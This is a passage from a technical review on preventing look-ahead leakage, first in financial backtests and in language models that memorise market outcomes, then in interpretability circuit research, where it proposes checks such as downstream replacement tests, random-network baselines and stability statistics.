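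Suppose a model predicts how a share price will develop over the next three months, so that the label for month $t$ uses prices from months $t$ to $t+3$. There are 60 months of data, and the test block is months 25 to 30. The test labels therefore use prices from months 25 to 33. Purging removes every training month whose label uses any of the same prices:

$$t + 3 \ge 25 \quad \text{and} \quad t \le 33$$

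Outside the test block, this applies to months 22 to 24 and 31 to 33. For example, the label for month 24 uses months 24 to 27, so training on it would give the model part of the answer for month 25.

The inputs can overlap with the test labels too. If the model's input is the average price over the current month and the two before it, the input for month 34 uses the prices from months 32 to 34, two of which also appear in the test labels. An embargo removes additional months after the test block. Two months are enough here, because the input for month 36 starts at month 34.

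| Months | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | Training | Labels end by month 24 |
| 22–24 | Purged | Labels overlap with test labels |
| 25–30 | Test | Labels use months 25 to 33 |
| 31–33 | Purged | Labels overlap with test labels |
| 34–35 | Embargo | Inputs overlap with test labels |
| 36–60 | Training | No overlap |

No embargo is needed before the test block, because a forecaster in month 25 could legitimately know earlier prices. The length of the embargo after the block is a matter of judgement, because an event can affect a market for longer than the period covered by any average in the formula.

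Even with purging and an embargo, the model in cross-validation learns from months 36 to 60 before it predicts month 25, so the test does not simulate real trading. This is acceptable for testing whether a relationship holds across periods, but not for estimating what an investor would have earned. A walk-forward test at the start of month 25 could train only on months 1 to 21, because the label for month 22 would not yet be complete.

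### Proving that a backtest has no leak

With many data sources and processing steps, it is easy to overlook a leak. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) treats the absence of leaks as a property that a computer might verify. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two versions of the data that agree on everything available by date $t$, written $I \approx_t I'$, and let $D_t$ be the decision that the program makes at that date. The program is free of look-ahead if, for every date and every such pair,

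$$I \approx_t I' \;\Rightarrow\; D_t(I) = D_t(I')$$

One can test this by changing later data and checking whether any earlier decision changes. The test also finds indirect leaks. For example, changing the consumption figures for 1998 and re-running the original procedure for cay would change the value for 1970, because it would change the weights used to calculate that value.

A single changed decision proves a leak, but unchanged decisions can't rule one out, however many there are. The paper shows that no method can certify every leak-free program, because such a method would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The paper does give a linear-time check for a restricted class of programs, in which the date a figure becomes available can't depend on the figure's value. This condition fails if companies publish bad results later than good ones.

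### Language models that remember the outcome

Traders and researchers now ask language models to make investment decisions or predict events as if it were some earlier date. A model trained on text up to 2024 may have learned how a share moved in 2018. Limiting the inputs to data available at the earlier date doesn't prevent this, because the later information is in the model's weights. Removing company names may not help, since a model can sometimes recognise the company from context.

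The usual test compares a model's results before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had models trade five large technology shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Holding the shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows the models' returns minus the return from holding, in percentage points. The Pitinf models are commercial models with an effective cutoff of January 2020, before both periods.

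| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

The ordinary models did much better in 2021, which was within their training data, while the Pitinf models' results hardly changed. This is consistent with the ordinary models having memorized how the shares moved. But the performance of a simple rule that buys recent losers also fell by 10.8 points, even though the rule uses no future information. Some of the models' decline could therefore reflect differences between the two periods, and five shares over two periods are too few to tell how much.

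Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, identified a more general problem with such comparisons. They scored five leading models on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern researchers usually take as a sign of leakage. This can happen even without leakage, because a model has more information about the period near its cutoff and that information then becomes outdated. They proved that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions a test includes.

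They also calculated how much a partial memory can improve a score. Let $P_{hon}$ be the probability that a model would give using only legitimate knowledge, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If memory moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth,

$$P = (1 - w)P_{hon} + wY$$

the squared error falls by a share $w(2 - w)$. For example, if an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that then happens, the squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With $w = 0.5$, the forecast becomes 70% and the error 0.09, so half of the memory gives three quarters of the benefit. Leakage matters most for surprising outcomes, because an honest forecast of 90% would leave little error to remove.

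The simpler of Zhang and Stadie's two proposed ways to measure leakage is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and may underestimate it because the training data may not yet include text about the latest events.

The alternative is to compare the model with one whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. If the first model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones and the second model's rises by 0.03, the estimated leakage is 0.03. This works only if both models' errors would have changed by the same amount without leakage. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overestimates leakage.

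To validate the methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leaked information in one of two otherwise matching models. The methods detected the leak, tracked its amount and found no leakage in the clean model. In leading models, the methods found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs of five models that had looked suspicious in the usual comparison.

### Removing the memory

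The most direct solution is to train a model only on text written before a fixed date, as researchers have done with Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. But the cutoff has to come before every event in the backtest, so the model becomes more outdated as the test goes on. Testing many dates properly would take a series of models.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, correct an existing model while it writes its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other leaves out these data and encourages the model to recall what happened. If $M(x)$ is the list of scores for the next token, the corrected probabilities are

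$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((1 + \alpha)M(x_{data}) - \alpha M(x_{recall})\big)$$

Suppose the model scores "buy" 1 point higher than "sell" with the data prompt and 2 points higher with the recall prompt. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected difference is $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$. If these are the only options, the correction lowers the probability of "buy" from 73% to 62%.

The strength $\alpha$ varies with the company and date. A model may favour a company because it has memorised a particular price rise or because it favours that company in general, and FinCAD is meant to remove only the effect of memorisation. It therefore corrects only on dates when the model is more confident than usual about the company's shares, and corrects less if this confidence hardly varies over time.

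Li and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the most affected model, it lowered the average return in backtests from 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%. Removing memories could explain this drop, but so could damaging the model's reasoning. However, results for 2025, after the models' cutoffs, changed little for the three larger models, and average accuracy on general reasoning tests fell by at most 1.7 percentage points for four of the five. The method also raised the rank correlation between eleven models' results for 2010–2020 and for 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846.

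FinCAD itself uses some later information. To set the scale of the correction, Li and colleagues measured how confident each model was on dates after its cutoff, though they did not use the actual returns. They suggest setting the scale on an earlier period and testing on a later one, but have not tried this.

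## Safeguards for causal claims about circuits

Circuit research has no agreed equivalent of the routine checks that finance uses to keep future information out of a backtest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an account of a network is complete, minimal or generalisable.

The procedure in the table combines checks that researchers already use with checks adapted from estimation theory and finance. A "proposal" is a step that seems not to have been tested on a trained network in any published work.

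| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. State what kind of claim it is | Recent work recommends it |
| 2. Declare the information set | Proposal |
| 3. Refit the tool without later layers or tokens, and report the gap | Researchers have compared such versions, but not to measure leakage |
| 4. Use separate prompts for selection and evaluation, without near-duplicates | Tested, except for systematic purging |
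| 5. Replace the downstream layers and refit | Proposal, related to existing randomisation tests |
| 6. Run the tool on random networks and control labels | Tested |
| 7. Intervene at the site, block the hand-off between layers, and try adversarial ablations | Tested separately |

### The claim and what went into it

A typical circuit claim covers both what part of a network represents and what that representation causes. For the prompt about Dallas, a researcher might claim that a middle layer represents Texas and that later layers use this representation to produce "Austin". Steps 3 and 5 check the first part of this claim, and the interventions in step 7 test the second.

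*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard analysis did not correct for testing many regions at once. Another error the paper lists is measuring one thing and claiming another, such as treating a successful linear probe as evidence that the network computes the concept.

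Step 2 is to list everything that went into the explanation, as the table does for the main tools. The last column gives a common way of selecting results, though the method varies between studies.

| Tool | Reads | Training or search target | Common selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer | The same layer | Passages where a feature is most active |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output | Features with the most influence on the answer |
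| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Features with the most influence on the answer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and all later ones | Layers where a feature has a large decoder norm |
| Acausal crosscoder | All the layers it covers | The same layers | Layers where a feature has a large decoder norm |
| Tuned lens | One layer | The model's final probabilities | The first layer that gives the model's answer |
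| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | One layer | The model's final probabilities | Passages where a feature is most active |
| Answer probe | One layer | The model's later answer | The layer with the best score |
| Distributed alignment search | One layer, in two runs | The output that a proposed algorithm predicts | The layer with the best score |
| VPD importance values | All layers and token positions | The model's output under ablation | Subcomponents that matter for one answer |
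| Automatic circuit search | Activations from the whole run | The model's output | Prompts the model answers correctly |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | The same activation, after training on summaries that predict later text | Claims that recur at nearby tokens |
| Written feature label | Passages that may continue past the token | None | Passages where a feature is most active |

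Of the sparse models, only the ordinary autoencoder and the per-layer transcoder use later layers as neither inputs nor targets. These two differ slightly, because a transcoder feature is evidence about the MLP's computation, not about what the MLP's input already represented.

A declaration can be short. For one feature in a graph like those of Ameisen and colleagues, it might state that the feature reads layer 3, that its training targets were the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 18, that it is one of 40 features left after pruning by influence on the answer, and that the researcher used only prompts the model answered correctly. A reader can then see that later computation could have affected the explanation through the training targets, the pruning and the choice of prompts.

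### Refitting without the later layers

Step 3 is to refit the tool with its inputs and targets cut off at the layer in question, or with its text cut off at the token, and see whether the description survives. If $S$ is the score that supports the claim, the gap at layer $\ell$ is

$$G_\ell = S_{all} - S_{\le \ell}$$

In the XOR network, the layer-0 neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ cover $a$ XOR $b$, and $n_3$ and $n_4$ cover $c$ XOR $d$. An acausal crosscoder feature that copied layer 1's answer gave each of the four neurons a weight of 1/3.

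The conjunction explains one ninth of the variance in layer 0. The best single feature for layer 0 alone explains a third. One such feature is $n_1 - n_2$, which depends only on $a$ and $b$, and $n_3 - n_4$ does equally well. The gap is therefore negative, and the conjunction disappears from the description. Joint training favours the conjunction only because the objective also includes reconstructing layer 1. Over both layers together, the conjunction explains 29% of the variance and $n_1 - n_2$ explains 27%.

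A positive gap is harder to interpret because the cut-off version may be too small. For example, the weakly causal crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues needed several times as many features as the acausal one. Researchers should repeat the comparison with larger dictionaries to see whether the gap closes. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison also removed only one of the two ways later layers can influence the features, because the weakly causal version still had later layers among its targets.

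A probe trained to predict the model's answer can't be refitted in this way, because its target is an answer the model produces later. Researchers can instead use a text-only predictor trained on the same answers.

### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often generate prompts from templates. If they split these prompts at random, the evaluation set will contain near-copies of the prompts they used to find the circuit. They can prevent this by holding out whole templates and names, and discarding any prompt that combines held-out templates or names with ones used to find the circuit. This is the equivalent of purging in finance.

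Suppose there are 1,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, from 10 templates, 20 pairs of names and 5 objects. A researcher holds out 2 templates and 4 pairs of names:

| Prompts | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 templates with 16 pairs of names | 640 | Finding the circuit |
| 2 held-out templates with 4 held-out pairs | 40 | Evaluation |
| Held-out template or held-out names, but not both | 320 | Discarded |

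This removes almost a third of the data, so it works best when prompts are easy to generate. The five objects still appear in both sets, which could matter because GPT-2 small's errors on these sentences partly depend on the object. The researcher also has to choose the layer, the pruning threshold and the type of ablation before looking at the evaluation prompts.

Testing on held-out prompts can't catch every problem. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in GPT-2 small that passed this kind of test, and detecting them requires changing the network.

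### The downstream replacement test

A description of what layer 5 contains should not change when layer 6 does, provided that layer 5 and everything before it stay the same. To test this in step 5, the researcher freezes the upstream layers, replaces the downstream ones, refits the tool and compares the old and new descriptions of the upstream layers. A description of layer 5's effects may change, because those effects depend on later layers. This is like changing later prices in a backtest and checking whether any earlier decision changes.

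In the XOR network, let the new layer 1 compute only $a$ XOR $b$, so that $y' = n_1 + n_2$. The crosscoder feature copies the new output, which is active on half of the 16 inputs. The least-squares weights for layer 0 are now

$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_1, y')}{\mathrm{Var}(y')} = \frac{1/4 - 1/8}{1/4} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_3 = w_4 = \frac{1/8 - 1/8}{1/4} = 0$$

| | Original layer 1 | New layer 1 |
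|---|---|---|
| Network's output | $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ | $a \text{ XOR } b$ |
| What the layer-0 neurons compute | $n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4$ | The same |
| Feature's layer-0 weights | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) |
| Inputs on which removing $n_3$ changes the output | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Layer 0 is the same in both networks, so the change in the weights must come from layer 1. The crosscoder fails as a description of what layer 0 represents. The last row also changes, but it should, because it describes the effect of $n_3$ on the output.

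A weakly causal crosscoder can also fail the test. Its encoder reads only layer 0, but training would change the function it computes from $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1)$ to $n_1 + n_2$. The test can therefore detect leakage through training targets, which checking only the tool's inputs would miss.

Decoder norms can miss a change in a vector's direction. The length of the layer-0 decoder vector hardly changes, from 0.67 to 0.71, so a plot of norms would look much the same. But the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is only 0.71.

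In a real model, refitting can also change a description by chance, as it did for the end-to-end autoencoders of Braun and colleagues. Let $D(F)$ be the description obtained with downstream layers $F$, let $F'$ be the replacement, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two fits that differ only in their seeds. For a suitable distance $d$, the change to report is

$$\Delta = d\big(D(F), D(F')\big) - d\big(D_1(F), D_2(F)\big)$$

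Testing only one replacement for layer 1 is not enough, because if the new layer doubled the old output, the decoder vector's direction would stay the same and the test would not detect the leak. Researchers could try random weights of the same size, layers from an earlier point in training, and layers retrained on another task.

Failing the test also needs careful interpretation, because a dictionary has a limited number of features, and how many are left for the upstream part may depend on the downstream layers. In the XOR network, a crosscoder with four extra features could give each layer-0 neuron its own feature and would pass the test. A failure therefore applies only to the fitted dictionary, not to crosscoders in general.

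### The older test in the other direction

The nearest precedents are randomisation tests for saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised a classifier's weights, both progressively from the last layer down and in one layer at a time.

When the researchers randomised the model's layers, plain gradients changed, as an explanation of the output should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Other methods' maps of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. The conclusion therefore depended on the measure, as it does when decoder vectors are compared by norm or by direction.

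Guided Backpropagation also points to a weakness in the replacement test, because a description that never changes would pass. An edge detector doesn't depend on layer 6, but it doesn't depend on layer 5 either. Researchers should therefore randomise the upstream layers as well:

| Description of | After replacing downstream layers | After randomising upstream layers |
|---|---|---|
| What a layer represents | Should stay the same | Should change |
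| What effect a layer has | May change | Should change |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests baselines that include a related procedure, giving one block of a network new random weights. It uses such baselines to check whether a finding would appear without the learned computation, not whether a description of earlier computation includes effects of later computation.

### Networks that have learned nothing

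Step 6 measures how much a tool finds in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label the features, then scored how well the labels predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

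However, features from random networks usually responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as running random baselines.

Randomising the tool instead of the network also gives reason for caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed either the directions of an autoencoder's features or their activation patterns at random. These versions scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

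*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{obs}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$. If 3 of 100 random networks do as well, $\hat{p} = 4/101$, or about 4%. Twenty random networks are enough for a result below 5%, provided that none of them matches the trained one.

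The paper tried this on probes for whether film reviews were positive, using the language model BERT and 100 randomised copies. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but at no layer did it do significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, the probe did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The comparison measures what the learned layers add, and the paper points out that the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

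Random networks can't isolate leakage, because their earlier and later layers are both random. A tool could do much better on a trained network than on a random one because it uses what the later layers computed. Control labels can't isolate leakage either, because they test only for memorising.

### Blocking the hand-off

Researchers can't determine which parts of a network matter by matching its output alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$, and the output is "$A$ or $B$". A circuit containing either component alone reproduces every output. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while the $B$-only circuit predicts 0. Interventions on single components therefore show that a full explanation must include both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions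 will distinguish the candidate circuits.

A claim that a circuit works in several steps needs a further test, because removing a component doesn't show which later part of the network used its output. Researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder skips a step in the XOR network, and they proposed a test that blocks the connection between the two layers while leaving both layers in place.

In that network, this means giving layer 1 each layer-0 neuron's average value, 1/4, instead of its actual value. The four averages add up to 1, so layer 1 outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$ for every input, and the network never outputs "true". If layer 1 computed its output directly from the input bits, as the transcoder suggested, blocking the connection would not change the output.

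If two layers each read the input and add to the same feature, blocking the connection between them leaves both contributions intact. But a later layer may also read the feature just to strengthen it, and blocking the connection then removes its contribution even though it computed nothing new. Comparing the direction a layer reads with the direction it writes can help identify such cases. Similar directions probably mean the layer is strengthening a feature, and very different directions suggest a new result.

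Similar tests already work on language models. Janiak and colleagues blocked one attention head's output from reaching six later heads and found that those heads then stopped erasing that output. Blocking a single feature is harder because features share neurons and directions, and backup components may compensate.

Adversarial ablation helps to check whether an explanation correctly describes the information that earlier computation passes to later computation. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes an angled bracket, to which it assigns a probability of 0.547. When they removed the output of layer 1's attention at the last token, the probability fell to 0.015, so the model needs information that this layer brings in. But when they removed the corresponding parts from their explanation, with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1. It fell, to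 0.021, only when they used adversarial ablation. Random ablation is not a substitute. For the sentence about the princess, a circuit selected with random ablations kept 14 subcomponents, yet adversarial ablation still reduced the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005.

### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Even without leakage, a circuit may depend on the researcher's prompts and settings. Several recent studies have proposed statistical standards for this.

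Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues defined three strict tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt. In the independence test, the network's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one the researchers added at random.

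Two circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed all three tests. Among circuits found in trained networks, one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for the Mary and John sentences and for choosing a later year failed all three, though they were still far from being random parts of the network. The minimality test corrects for the number of connections tested. Without this kind of correction, a researcher who tested 1,000 irrelevant neurons at the 5% level would expect about 50 false discoveries.

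Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They resampled the prompts 100 times, repeated the circuit search each time, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.561 across models and tasks. New prompts of the same kind gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and their own resampling average falls below that threshold. They also recommend varying the replacement activations and reporting when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

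Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined the choice of settings more systematically. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John sentences, and converted each resulting circuit into a standard statement by a fixed rule. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 47.9% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. Two randomly chosen combinations would disagree about this with a probability of

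$$1 - (0.479^2 + 0.436^2 + 0.085^2) \approx 0.57$$

Much of the disagreement came from different circuit sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the probability was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore give some information about where the behaviour happens, but an analyst's settings can still shift its apparent location from early to late layers.

Mahale proposes that researchers declare all defensible settings and report what share of them leads to the most common statement about the circuit. For statements specifying both the circuit's layers and its size, this share was 41.1%, below the 80% required by the study's most lenient standard. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement about the full statement only from 73% to 59%. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations of settings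 produced no circuit, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### What the checks cost, and what they miss

Some of these steps take little compute. Many random baselines don't require retraining the model, and resampling can reuse stored activations. Cut-off dictionaries take more compute because they need more features, though Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more efficient code could greatly reduce the amount. The downstream replacement test takes the most, since every replacement requires a new fit. Researchers could begin with a small model, or with a few layers on either side of the site.

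Exploratory work doesn't need all these safeguards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses, and working back from later computation is often the quickest way to find one. An acausal crosscoder can show that a feature persists through many layers, and a graph traced back from an answer can suggest where to look. Researchers found the "rabbit" features with such a graph, then tested them by intervening at the line break. The stricter steps apply once a researcher claims that the early site already held the content.

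The embargo used in finance doesn't work well for neural networks. In the share-price example, two extra months were enough because the model's inputs covered only three months. The residual stream has no such limit, since information stays there until a layer deletes it. If a researcher trained a layer-5 feature on layers 5 and 9 but not 6 to 8, the target at layer 9 would still contain what the omitted layers had written, so the researcher has to drop all the later targets.

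A tool can also pass every check for leakage and still be wrong. Olah's one-layer transcoder memorised a repeated data point, but it had no later layers to influence it, so a test that replaces downstream layers would leave its description unchanged.
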